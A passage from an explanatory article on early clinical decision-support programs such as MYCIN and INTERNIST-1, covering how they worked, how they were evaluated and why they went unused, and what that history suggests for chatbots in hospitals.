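# Shelved diagnostic programs, overridden alerts, and what they predict about chatbots in hospitals

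## What is clinical decision support, and what is its history said to predict?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient. Universities and hospitals have built it since the 1970s, with results that are hard to reconcile. MYCIN, a Stanford University program, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), outside experts who did not know that one prescriber was a computer accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions and, on average, 55.5% of those from five Stanford faculty specialists. Yet doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. Drug-safety warnings became one of the most common kinds of decision support, although clinicians dismiss the vast majority of them, according to *Alert Fatigue* (PSNet, 2019), a primer on a patient-safety site that the US government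 funds.

The puzzle has become topical again since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and clinicians began to try it on their own cases. *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (2026), a journal editorial, looks for lessons about today's AI in a program for diagnosing abdominal pain that researchers at the University of Leeds built decades ago. Whether such lessons apply to current AI depends on what happened to the older programs, and saying only that they failed leaves out too much.

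### The software and its vocabulary

ONC, the US federal office for health computing, uses the term "clinical decision support" broadly. Its page *Clinical Decision Support* includes documentation templates and patient reminders as well as diagnostic help. The historical comparison concerns a narrower kind of software. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes traditional systems as software that matches one patient's characteristics against a store of medical knowledge and gives the clinician a recommendation. For example, such a program might suggest a lower dose for a patient with failing kidneys.

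Many of the early programs were expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules or disease descriptions written by human experts. A rule has the form "if this is true of the patient, then conclude that", and the program chains many rules together. MYCIN, for example, could use a meningitis patient's age and spinal-fluid results to work out which organisms were likely and which drugs would work against them.

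An electronic health record is a hospital's computer system for patient notes, results and orders. A nurse might open it to see whether this morning's blood test has come back. With computerized order entry, clinicians enter drug and test orders directly into a computer, which can then check them. For example, when a doctor prescribes penicillin, the software can compare the order with the patient's recorded allergies.

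Such a check may produce an alert, which is a warning or reminder that the software shows without being asked. Coiera (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, gives the example of a clinician who orders a blood transfusion and sees a message that the patient's haemoglobin is above the usual threshold for one. The clinician may answer that the patient is actively bleeding and go ahead. Dismissing an alert and carrying on with the original order is called an override, and in this case it is good medicine.

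A large language model is an AI model that has learned from vast amounts of text and can answer questions and write prose on almost any subject. Nobody writes its medical rules one by one. A hospital might use one to turn a week of progress notes into a draft letter for the patient's family doctor. A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational product built on such a model and is not limited to one medical task. In *Can AI Make Medicine More Human?*, Rodman (2024), a Boston physician and historian of medicine, recalls asking ChatGPT what he might be missing one evening while he stood in the room of a pregnant patient, who had agreed to this and whose severe abdominal pain had baffled the specialists.

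### Advice on request and advice without a request

Pusic and Ansermino (2004), in *Clinical decision support systems*, classify the software by how it interacts with the clinician. They call advice "solicited" when the clinician asks for it, and include MYCIN in that category. A doctor who wanted MYCIN's opinion would have had to start a session and enter the facts of the case. Rodman's question to ChatGPT was also a request for advice, though a much quicker one.

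Unrequested advice comes from rules that run in the background. Pusic and Ansermino describe an example from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. A laboratory technician enters a potassium result of 2.9 millimoles per litre, which is low. The computer searches for rules that mention potassium and finds one about patients who take digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when potassium falls. If this patient takes digoxin, the computer pages the responsible doctor, who may be thinking about another patient.

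Software that gives advice only on request typically fails because clinicians don't use it. They must put in effort before they get anything from it, and they must first notice that they need help. A doctor who feels sure of a diagnosis does not ask, even when the diagnosis is wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Shortliffe (2019), who created MYCIN as a doctoral student, writes that the field has known for decades how hard it is to motivate clinicians to use a tool when they must interact with it themselves.

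Background rules avoid that problem because they can warn a doctor who has overlooked a dangerous combination and so would not have looked for advice. But while a computer can easily produce extra warnings, each one takes up some of the clinician's attention, and a rule broad enough to catch the rare oversight will also fire for many patients whose doctors already know about the problem. Clinicians can hardly leave these rules unused, since the messages appear anyway, but they can dismiss them.

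A chatbot can give advice on request or unrequested, depending on how it is used. Ordinarily it responds only when asked, so MYCIN is the closer precedent. Rodman proposes a second-opinion service that doctors would order through the electronic health record, which would also be advice on request. But he also imagines AI agents that read doctors' notes, listen to their conversations with patients and prompt the doctors to consider a forgotten diagnosis. That advice would be unrequested, so the history of alerts would be more relevant, even if the underlying language model were the same.

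### Four outcomes that "failed adoption" runs together

Some programs, most famously MYCIN, were never deployed. Its developers write in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter of their 1984 book on the program, that after late 1978 they kept it running only for demonstrations and student projects. They had not tried it on a ward because they expected doctors to find it unacceptable for practical reasons. MYCIN's history is therefore only indirect evidence of what clinicians would have done with it.

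Other software was deployed and then dropped. *We can learn from the past in AI/Medicine* (Reiter, 2024), an essay by a computer scientist, mentions Babyl, a digital health service in Rwanda that was launched with great emphasis on AI. A fifth of the population used it at its peak, but it has since closed. Patients used Babyl directly, so it is related to decision support for clinicians but is not an example of it. Wide use evidently does not guarantee that a service will last. A closure also does not show that users disliked the advice, because a sponsor can run out of money, or the one person who kept the medical knowledge current can leave.

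Drug-safety alerts illustrate a different outcome, in which the software stays in use but clinicians override most of its alerts. One cause is alert fatigue, which means that clinicians respond less to alerts after receiving many, especially repeated or irrelevant ones. According to PSNet's primer, most of these alerts are clinically inconsequential and clinicians should ignore them, but harm occurs when clinicians also ignore the few that matter. An override rate is therefore hard to interpret without the alerts' positive predictive value, the share that point to a real problem.

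Finally, clinicians can trust software too much once it is deployed. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting a computer's advice when it is wrong and the clinician could have known better. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) addresses this danger in its guidance on which programs are not regulated as medical devices. One condition is that the software lets clinicians review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation.

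These outcomes need to be distinguished because their remedies can conflict, and a hospital that mistakes one for the other could easily make its problem worse. Sutton and colleagues list alert fatigue and excessive trust as separate harms. To reduce fatigue, they recommend fewer disruptive alerts for non-critical issues. To counter excessive trust in an inaccurate system, they suggest design changes that prompt extra checks or ask clinicians to confirm an order.

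Adoption statistics do little to show what goes wrong with decision support. Sutton and colleagues cite an estimate that 41% of US hospitals with electronic records had decision support in 2013. A hospital counts the same in that estimate whether its doctors override nearly every alert or follow nearly every alert, including the mistaken ones.

### What people take the history to predict

A few dates fix the order of events.

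- 1954: The psychologist Paul Meehl shows that simple statistical models can beat the average doctor at some diagnostic tasks.
- 1978: MYCIN's developers end active work on the program.
- 1980: HELP, a hospital information system with built-in alerts, begins operation.
- About 2010: US hospitals begin to move their records onto computers in large numbers.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

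The strong form of the prediction is that hospitals will shelve chatbots, or clinicians will ignore them, as happened with the older software. The best argument for it is that the usual explanations for why MYCIN went unused stopped applying long ago. Interweave Consulting (2017), a blog, quotes a writer who points out that computing power and electronic records are no longer the bottleneck, yet medicine still does not use MYCIN or almost any of its successors. The writer thinks this is because doctors choose an antibiotic in seconds, almost without noticing, and so have little reason to consult anything. If that is right, they would have little reason to consult a better program either. However, the passage predates ChatGPT by five years. It also concerns a decision that doctors find easy, so the argument is weaker for baffling cases, such as the one that led Rodman to turn to his phone.

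The weak form of the prediction is that accuracy alone does not get a tool used. Reiter defends this version, citing Meehl's models, MYCIN and IBM's Watson, a 2010s venture on which the company spent billions, as systems that promised or delivered good decisions but did not win a lasting place in clinics. He concludes that a good score on a set of test cases does not show whether a tool is useful in real clinical work, whether it can spread beyond the hospital that first tried it, or whether it repays its cost better than the alternatives. He does not forecast failure, and says he sees huge potential. MYCIN's developers had reached much the same view by 1982, when they published an editorial titled "Good Advice is Not Enough".

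Both forms rely on a reading of the record that some specialists dispute. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, judged that few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants to physicians. Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, agreed that no single diagnostic system was widely used but called the familiar complaint about this misleading, because diagnostic systems, many of them simple, had become ubiquitous. The two statements are compatible, since the first concerns programs that advise a doctor on a whole case, while Miller also counted simpler software. Anyone defending the strong form therefore has to explain why chatbots should go largely unused like the consultant programs rather than spread like the simple tools.

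Optimists argue that chatbots remove the old obstacles. In *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Deliver on Its Promise in Health Care?*, the economist Brynjolfsson and the physician Wachter (2023) accept that new general-purpose technologies often take many years to deliver benefits and that health care is slower than most industries, but they argue that AI which generates text may shorten the wait. In an interview with Colliver (2023), published in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Transform Health Care*, Wachter explained that the new tools are easy to use and need little new hardware because clinicians already do much of their work on computers. The share of US hospitals with an electronic health record rose from under 10% in 2008 to over 90% in 2023. *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship to Reduce Mortality*, a 2024 review, similarly attributes the shelving of MYCIN to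 the time it took to enter data and the absence of personal computers.

Wachter is optimistic about the new tools, but he expected their early gains to come in scheduling, note-writing and letters to insurers. He thinks the medical AI of the 1960s to 1980s "failed miserably" mostly because its developers took on the hardest problem, replacing the doctor's brain in diagnosis. Chatbots could therefore succeed in hospitals as he hoped without resolving the question about diagnostic advice that MYCIN left open.

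The weak form is also compatible with this optimism. If clinicians adopt chatbots because they are quick and already at hand, then convenience will have led to adoption where accuracy could not, and Reiter and Wachter are both right. Wachter does disagree with the strong form, and evidence could settle much of that disagreement. The strong form would be supported if usage logs showed use falling once the novelty had passed, if hospitals let their licences lapse, or if clinicians dismissed unrequested advice even when it was correct. Years of routine use across many hospitals, for decisions about particular patients, would be strong evidence against it. A survey in which doctors call chatbots promising would provide very little evidence either way.

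The weak form gains support if clinicians choose a tool that fits their work better over a more accurate one, and loses support if use follows accuracy regardless of fit. If the claim about obstacles is right, doctors should use a chatbot more where it can read the patient's record than where they must retype or paste the details. If hospitals remove that chore and doctors still don't use the chatbot, then typing was not the main obstacle.

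Measuring over-trust requires a different kind of study, because a usage log records a doctor's acceptance of an answer the same way whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers have to give some clinicians deliberately wrong advice and compare their decisions with those of clinicians who worked without it.

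## Why was MYCIN shelved after specialists rated it above specialists?

MYCIN began as a plan for a program that would give doctors advice they hadn't asked for. In the early 1970s Stanley Cohen, who headed clinical pharmacology at Stanford, was developing a program that warned doctors about drugs that interact badly. He had brought in a computer scientist, Bruce Buchanan, and a medical student, Edward Shortliffe. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the first chapter of the developers' 1984 book, the three began to discuss a similar program that would watch doctors' antibiotic prescriptions and warn about poor ones. It would have needed an expert's knowledge of antibiotics and data from three separate Stanford computers, in the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology laboratory. The group decided to build the expertise into a consultation program that doctors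 would question from a terminal. This appealed to them partly because the doctor would type in the data, so nobody had to link the three computers yet. The need to type in data later became one of the main reasons for giving up on MYCIN.

MYCIN's developers had strong evidence that doctors needed help. In one study they cite, 340 of 1,035 consecutive patients at a community hospital received antibiotics or similar drugs, and a panel of physicians and pharmacists judged only 13% of the treatment decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. Choosing drugs is hard partly because a laboratory usually takes a day or two to identify an organism. A very sick patient cannot wait that long, so the doctor has to work out which organisms are likely and pick drugs that cover them.

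### How the program reached its advice

Specialists on the project stated what they knew as if-then rules. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) gives Rule 37 as an example. It applies when the organism has not yet been identified for certain. If the organism is gram-negative (it does not keep the dye in a standard laboratory stain), is shaped like a rod and grows in air, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The first version of MYCIN had 200 such rules and later versions had about 500.

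The program used the rules by backward chaining, which means starting from a goal and looking for the facts that would establish it. MYCIN's goal was to recommend treatment for any organism that needed it. A consultation opened roughly like this:

1. The program must first establish whether the patient has an organism that needs treatment.
2. Rule 90 concludes that an organism needs treatment if it is associated with significant disease. The program has no organisms on file yet, so it asks the doctor whether there are any.
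3. For each organism, the program now has to establish significance. Rule 38 concludes that an organism is probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body.
4. No rule can work out where a sample came from, so the program asks the doctor.

MYCIN prompted the doctor for laboratory results and used its rules only if the doctor did not know the answer. For matters of judgement, such as whether an organism had merely contaminated the sample, it tried its rules first and prompted the doctor only if they were inadequate. When one condition of a rule failed, the program skipped the rule's remaining conditions, which spared the doctor many pointless questions. The doctor could type "WHY" in response to a question to see the rule that had led to it.

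Because MYCIN used backward chaining, a doctor who knew the crucial fact could not volunteer it and had to wait for the right question. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains that the developers accepted this largely to avoid writing a program that could understand ordinary English. If the program controlled the dialogue, doctors could answer in one or two words. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the same book, puts the usual number of questions at 50 or 60, and it rose as the team added knowledge.

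Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so most rules had a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true). Rule 37 had a certainty factor of 0.8. Suppose the certainty was 1.0 that the organism was gram-negative, 0.8 that it was a rod, and 0.6 that it grew in air. The program would multiply the lowest of these, 0.6, by the rule's 0.8 to give the conclusion a certainty of 0.48.

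Often several rules supported the same conclusion. For two positive certainty factors X and Y, the program calculated

X + Y × (1 − X).

With factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule leaves the conclusion 0.4 short of complete certainty, and the second closes half of that gap. Applying the rules in the opposite order gives the same result.

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, by MYCIN's developers, describes several of the known weaknesses in this arithmetic. The total climbs towards 1 even when each rule is weak, so ten rules with a factor of 0.1 each produce about 0.65. The original treatment of contrary evidence was worse, because the program added up the evidence on each side and subtracted. If eight or nine rules had raised a conclusion to 0.999, a single contrary rule with a strength of 0.8 cut it to 0.199. MYCIN disregarded conclusions below 0.2,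 so one contrary rule could make the program discard a well-supported conclusion. From about 1977 the team divided the difference by one minus the smaller of the two strengths, which in this example gives 0.199 / 0.2, or about 0.99.

*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later showed that the original definition of the factors is inconsistent with the formulas for combining them. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe recommend belief networks, which have a firm basis in probability theory and overcome many of the factors' limitations. But these flaws don't explain why MYCIN went unused. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the 1984 book, reports that two members of the team varied the certainty factors over a wide range and found that the program's decisions on its best-known test cases hardly changed.

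### How the specialists judged it

Those test cases came from the third attempt to measure the quality of MYCIN's advice. In the first two, specialists reviewed its handling of 15 patients with bacteria in the blood and approved about 75% of the advice. This disappointed the developers, who thought the program should reach at least 90% before clinical use. But the reviewers knew they were judging a computer, and some objected to that. One doubted that a computer could sense how sick the patient was. Also, no one knew what score a human specialist would have received.

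Yu and colleagues dealt with both problems in a blinded study published in 1979. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten patients with meningitis from a county hospital's records, and the team wrote a detailed summary of each case. They ran the summaries through MYCIN and gave them to five Stanford faculty specialists, an infectious-disease fellow, a resident and a medical student. All eight could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. With the treatment the patient had actually received, this made ten prescriptions per case.

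Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated the prescriptions, presented in random order and a standard format. A prescription counted as acceptable if the evaluator thought it equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative. Each prescriber received 80 ratings, from eight evaluators on ten cases.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the prescription, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
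|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
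| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first on the main measure, ahead of all five faculty specialists, whose scores ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%. But when Yu and colleagues counted the cases in which a majority of evaluators accepted the prescription, MYCIN only tied with the treatment actually given, at 70%. The county hospital's doctors had reached 70% by prescribing generously. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, although one drug or none would have been enough in six of them. MYCIN prescribed more sparingly, and so failed to win a majority in three cases. In each of these it prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half the evaluators preferred a combination.

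MYCIN received only two more acceptable ratings than the best faculty member. The statistical test that Yu and colleagues report showed only that the ten prescribers did not all do equally well, which is unsurprising in a group that included a medical student. It did not show that MYCIN was better than the best specialists. The study was also smaller than its 80 ratings suggest, since one unusual patient could shift eight of them.

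The ten patients were also not typical. The physician looked for difficult cases and had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with no more than three viral cases. Yu and colleagues call the small number of cases their main limitation, but they defend the selection, arguing that consecutive admissions might have been too similar to test either the program or the doctors fully. The selection is a fair way to test the range of a program's knowledge, but it means that 65% is not a reliable estimate of how often specialists would have accepted MYCIN's advice on a hospital's ordinary meningitis patients.

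*The Problem of Evaluation* reports a later analysis of the same data that makes the contest look even closer. Two randomly chosen evaluators would disagree about four times in ten on whether a prescription was acceptable, so no one could have scored near 100%. The team also scored the evaluators' own choices, using the ratings other evaluators had given the same treatments. The evaluators averaged about 70%, and half of them beat all ten original prescribers, including MYCIN. They may have had an unfair advantage, because they could have looked through the ten prescriptions before writing their own.

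In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's developers make a more modest claim than the popular account does. They conclude that the outside experts disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with Stanford's specialists. This was a remarkable result for a 1970s program. But the evaluators saw only the finished prescriptions, so their ratings could not reflect the time and typing that a consultation took.

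### Why the developers stopped

Active work on MYCIN had already ended when the study appeared. The developers give several reasons, the first being that doctors may not feel a need that researchers can document. Most physicians seemed quite satisfied with the way they chose antibiotics, and the team doubted that they would go out of their way to ask for advice. Doctors at a teaching hospital perhaps needed less help than others, or did not want it. The developers were therefore designing for physicians outside the universities, whom they did not meet every day.

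Consulting MYCIN would also have been inconvenient. A doctor considering an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. MYCIN ran on a research computer called SUMEX. When SUMEX was busy, the program paused between questions, and a full consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. The team considered connecting SUMEX to the laboratory computers but lacked the resources. They also realised that a research machine would still not be reliable enough for doctors to depend on. Giving MYCIN its own computer would have been expensive. Rewriting it for a smaller one would have been laborious, as the developers knew from colleagues who had just converted another large program from the same programming language.

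The project was also losing funding and staff. The US National Institutes of Health supported it for its first three years. The developers could not find an agency that would pay for both the medicine and the computer science, so they applied for the two separately, and only the computer science won further funding. Agencies with clinical interests wanted finished programs to send to hospitals, and they seemed to believe that extending MYCIN to other infections only meant turning textbook sentences into rules. Two of the project's infectious-disease specialists, Stanton Axline and Victor Yu, were leaving Stanford. The developers also admit that they had lost enthusiasm for putting MYCIN into practice. They had found flaws in its design and preferred to work on them in new programs.

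MYCIN's developers write in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that they might have ignored the shortage of funds, the departures and their own waning interest, since the program was working and a clinical test would have taken relatively little extra effort. They decided against the test because they expected doctors to refuse to use MYCIN. Their explanation warrants some caution, because they wrote it several years later, when they had moved on to other projects, and a belief that doctors would have refused the program is a convenient reason for never having asked them. Still, people who wanted to flatter themselves would be unlikely to have admitted losing interest. It is also difficult to imagine many doctors spending half an hour at a terminal on a decision they normally made unaided.

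MYCIN's knowledge became outdated quickly once the updating stopped. In 1979, Yu and colleagues had listed its up-to-date knowledge among the reasons it performed well. The best treatment for one of the test patients had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals, and MYCIN's rules already included it. Within five years of the end of active work, a new group of antibiotics, the third-generation cephalosporins, had changed the treatment of several common infections. They worked against a broad range of bacteria and were less toxic than older drugs. To revive MYCIN in the mid-1980s, a hospital would have needed specialists to revise the rules as well as a computer to run them.

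### Did fear of lawsuits stop it?

In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's developers say that nobody used the program routinely because the necessary computers were too expensive, and its knowledge and interface had too many deficiencies for it to be cost-effective on such narrow problems. Another popular explanation is legal risk. *The Doctor Program That Outperformed Doctors*, a web post, attributes MYCIN's absence from clinics to concerns about liability and trust. This is plausible, because a doctor who followed bad advice from a computer might have to defend the decision in court, but the developers don't list liability among their reasons for stopping.

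The developers had thought about the law. Yu and colleagues listed legal implications among the questions that remained open in 1979, along with cost, acceptability to doctors and the effect on patients. *Major Lessons from This Work* mentions liability as one reason a program must explain its reasoning. A doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding the alternatives may be negligent, no matter who or what suggested it. The developers treated explanation as a design requirement, and MYCIN already had an imperfect way to meet it.

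*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports a survey of 146 physicians' views on computer consultants. Of the physicians, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty members or affiliated local doctors who mailed back a questionnaire. The physicians' answers gave each of 17 possible effects of computer consultants a score between −2 and +2, where a positive score meant that they thought the effect unlikely.

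On average, the physicians thought "serious legal and ethical problems", with malpractice as the example, slightly unlikely (+0.32). They thought only three of the effects likely on balance: more government control of medical practice (−0.26), patients blaming the computer for errors in their care (−0.23) and higher costs (−0.14).

Teach and Shortliffe also asked physicians to rate 15 demands of such a program, with a positive score meaning that the demand was important. The ability to explain its advice ranked first, at +1.42. Never making an error in planning treatment scored −0.25, and never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. These physicians were evidently prepared to accept a program that made mistakes if it could explain its advice, so the survey gives little support to the idea that doctors would have distrusted any fallible program.

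The survey has limits. More than half the respondents had signed up for a course on the subject. The doctors who received the questionnaire by post all had ties to Stanford, and only 41% of them returned it. Opinions about legal problems varied widely around the average, so many respondents probably did expect trouble. Most of the physicians had also never used the kind of program they were asked about. They thought it very unlikely that computer consultants would waste their time (+1.05) and gave only modest importance to avoiding typing (+0.26), but using MYCIN for half an hour might have changed their minds on both points.

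Teach and Shortliffe surveyed doctors nearly two years after work on MYCIN had stopped, but not hospital lawyers, insurers or manufacturers. Any of these might have raised legal objections if somebody had tried to install or sell the program, so liability could have become an obstacle later. But there is no good evidence that it influenced the decision in 1978, and the survey makes it doubtful that most doctors would have named it as their main worry.

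### The ward trial that never took place

The developers originally intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards. Their paper *The Problem of Evaluation* divides the development of an expert system into nine steps, from the first design to general release. The fourth step is a formal test of the program's decisions, and the fifth is a test of whether the intended users accept it in their own workplace. MYCIN completed the fourth step but never reached the fifth, so clinicians never had the chance to accept or reject it.

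MYCIN's developers only predicted that doctors would refuse to use it. Their prediction was informed, and they acted on it by designing their next program, ONCOCIN, to fit the routine of a cancer clinic. But a ward trial could have surprised them. Doctors might have given up at the first long pause, or they might have kept MYCIN for the rare case of meningitis that justified half an hour at a terminal.

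The forecast rested partly on two facts, the slow computer and the retyping, which better equipment could have fixed. It also rested on the claim that doctors felt no need for help, which matters more for later programs because faster computers would not have changed it. That claim is harder to believe, because the developers based it only on their impression of the doctors around them and never measured how often a doctor would have asked for MYCIN's advice if asking had been easy.

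## Why did programs that covered all of internal medicine fall out of use?

MYCIN could advise only on certain infections, so it was useful only once a doctor suspected one of them. A group at the University of Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-1 for an earlier and harder stage, when nobody yet knows why a patient is ill. They wanted it to diagnose anything in internal medicine, the specialty that deals with diseases of the internal organs in adults. That breadth makes INTERNIST-1 and its successors the closest precursors of a general-purpose chatbot.

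The idea came from Jack Myers, an eminent diagnostician who chaired Pittsburgh's department of medicine from 1955 to 1970. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers recalls noticing during those years that internal medicine had grown too large for any one person to know. He also noticed that busy doctors often failed to think of the right diagnosis even when they knew the relevant facts, particularly if the disease was unusual.

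### How INTERNIST-1 ranked diseases

Myers talked through dozens of published cases with Harry Pople, a computer scientist who knew no medicine, and Pople wrote a program to imitate Myers's reasoning. The first version included a lot of anatomy and physiology. It was slow and often got stuck in loops, so in 1972 they replaced it with a simpler version that compared the patient's findings with stored profiles of diseases. A finding could be a symptom, a test result or a fact such as the patient's age. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports that the program by then had profiles of more than 500 diseases and a vocabulary of about 3,550 findings.

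The ranking depended on three numbers:

- Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly a finding suggests a particular disease. A 5 means that the finding is enough to identify the disease.
- Frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding.
- Importance, from 1 to 5, is how badly the finding needs an explanation, whatever the disease. A massively enlarged spleen has an importance of 5 and loss of appetite has an importance of 1.

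The program converted these numbers into points on a steeply rising scale.

| Number | Points added for a finding that the disease explains (evoking strength) | Points subtracted for a finding of the disease that the patient lacks (frequency) | Points subtracted for a finding that the disease does not explain (importance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 10 |
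| 4 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 30 | 40 |

An invented patient has a history of alcoholism, tenderness under the right ribs, spidery blood vessels on the skin, jaundice and a fever, but a normal appetite. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by heavy drinking, the first three findings have an evoking strength of 2, jaundice has 1 and fever has 0. Together they add 10 + 10 + 10 + 4 + 1 = 35 points. Loss of appetite has a frequency of 4 in this disease, so its absence subtracts 15 points and leaves a score of 20. If the patient also had a massively enlarged spleen, which is not in the profile, the score would fall by another 40 points to −20.

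The program accepted a diagnosis only when it led its nearest competitor by at least 90 points, so a score of 20 in the invented case would be enough only if the competitor scored −70 or less. Two diseases counted as competitors if both together explained no more of the patient's findings than one of them did alone. Under this rule, another liver disease would probably compete with alcoholic hepatitis, whereas a brain disease might be present as well. If the lead was too small, the program asked more questions, starting with the patient's history and physical examination and leaving expensive or risky tests until later.

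Once INTERNIST-1 had accepted a diagnosis, it set aside every finding that the disease explained and started again with the rest. It then added points to diseases that often accompany the accepted one. After diagnosing alcoholic hepatitis, for example, it added 40 points to hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance that liver failure can cause. This let it find several illnesses in the same patient, and Myers remembered a case in which it correctly diagnosed eleven. But it could not withdraw a diagnosis when later evidence contradicted it.

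### The test on 19 hard cases

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In each case, an invited expert reasons from the patient's history to a diagnosis before the pathologists reveal the answer. The team looked through 42 cases and kept the 19 in which the program had a profile for every major diagnosis. Those 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses in total.

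| Result | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Invited experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diseases named that the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, compared with 28 for the hospital clinicians who had cared for the patients and 35 for the invited experts. This was a good result for a program that did little more than add and subtract points.

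However, the selection of cases made INTERNIST-1 look better than it was. Miller and colleagues argued that a case with a disease missing from the knowledge base would not be a fair test, and they were right as far as testing the program's reasoning. But a doctor with a baffling patient cannot exclude such cases, because nobody yet knows what the patient has. INTERNIST-1 could not have found all the major diagnoses in 23 of the 42 cases.

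Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use. Its most frequent error, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. One patient had low blood potassium, which can bring on hepatic encephalopathy. The program's profile of that disease did not separate causes from effects, so it treated the low potassium as explained by the encephalopathy and did not search for its cause.

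The program also could not reason about anatomy. In another case something was pressing on the patient's stomach, and INTERNIST-1 could not determine whether the pressure came from the pancreas or the liver. It diagnosed a liver tumour when the patient had an inflamed pancreas. It failed twice more because it could not judge severity, once with a low potassium level and once with widespread inflammation of the blood vessels.

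INTERNIST-1 also could not follow an illness over time. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) illustrates this with appendicitis, in which pain typically starts around the navel, moves to the lower right of the abdomen within hours and is followed by fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, might have had the lower pain and fever for a long time before any pain around the navel. A doctor would be unlikely to confuse the two patients, but the program received almost identical lists for them, differing only in whether the abdominal pain was described as acute or chronic.

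INTERNIST-1 also counted some evidence twice. For example, when a certain form of bilirubin, a yellow pigment, builds up in the blood, it usually appears in the urine too. The program awarded points for each finding as if the two were independent, and so favoured the most common explanation too heavily. The 1987 review *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* found that programs of this type also could not recognise how another disease or earlier treatment changes the way a disease appears.

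### What it cost to run and to maintain

A single case on INTERNIST-1 took 60 to 90 minutes of a clinician's time, according to Miller, who joined the project as a medical student in 1973. The clinician had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary, which eventually grew to about 5,000 findings, then type it in and wait. The program accepted only exact wording, such as "ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT".

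An hour's delay is more reasonable for a patient who has baffled everyone than for a routine choice of antibiotic, so the delay alone need not have ruled the program out. But few doctors could have run INTERNIST-1 at all. Like MYCIN, it ran on the SUMEX research computer at Stanford, and nobody could get an account there without support from a federal research grant. Its absence from ordinary practice is therefore no evidence that doctors disliked it.

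The medical knowledge took years to assemble. For each profile, a volunteer, often a senior medical student, spent two to four weeks reading 50 to 250 journal articles full time. Myers allowed a finding into the profile only if two separate groups had reported it in patients they had seen themselves. He then went through the draft in a seminar. Whenever the program missed a proven diagnosis, somebody, usually Myers, checked whether a gap in its knowledge was responsible. The work had taken 15 person-years by 1982 and about 50 by 2010.

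Myers's disease profiles did not date as quickly as MYCIN's advice on antibiotics, because the findings that an untreated disease produces change very slowly. Miller estimates that 1% to 3% of what is known about a typical disease's findings changes each year. With 500 profiles averaging 85 findings each, that is still roughly 400 to 1,300 changes a year, and somebody has to read the journals to find them.

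To correct the faults that the 1982 test had exposed, Pople designed a successor, CADUCEUS, that would represent time, anatomy and severity. But its disease profiles needed far more detail than INTERNIST-1's, and medical journals rarely described the course of a disease in a standard way. Myers remarked that he had already given a decade of his career to INTERNIST-1's knowledge and did not have another century to give. He and Miller kept the existing profiles and looked for a better way to use them.

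### The "Greek Oracle" and its replacement

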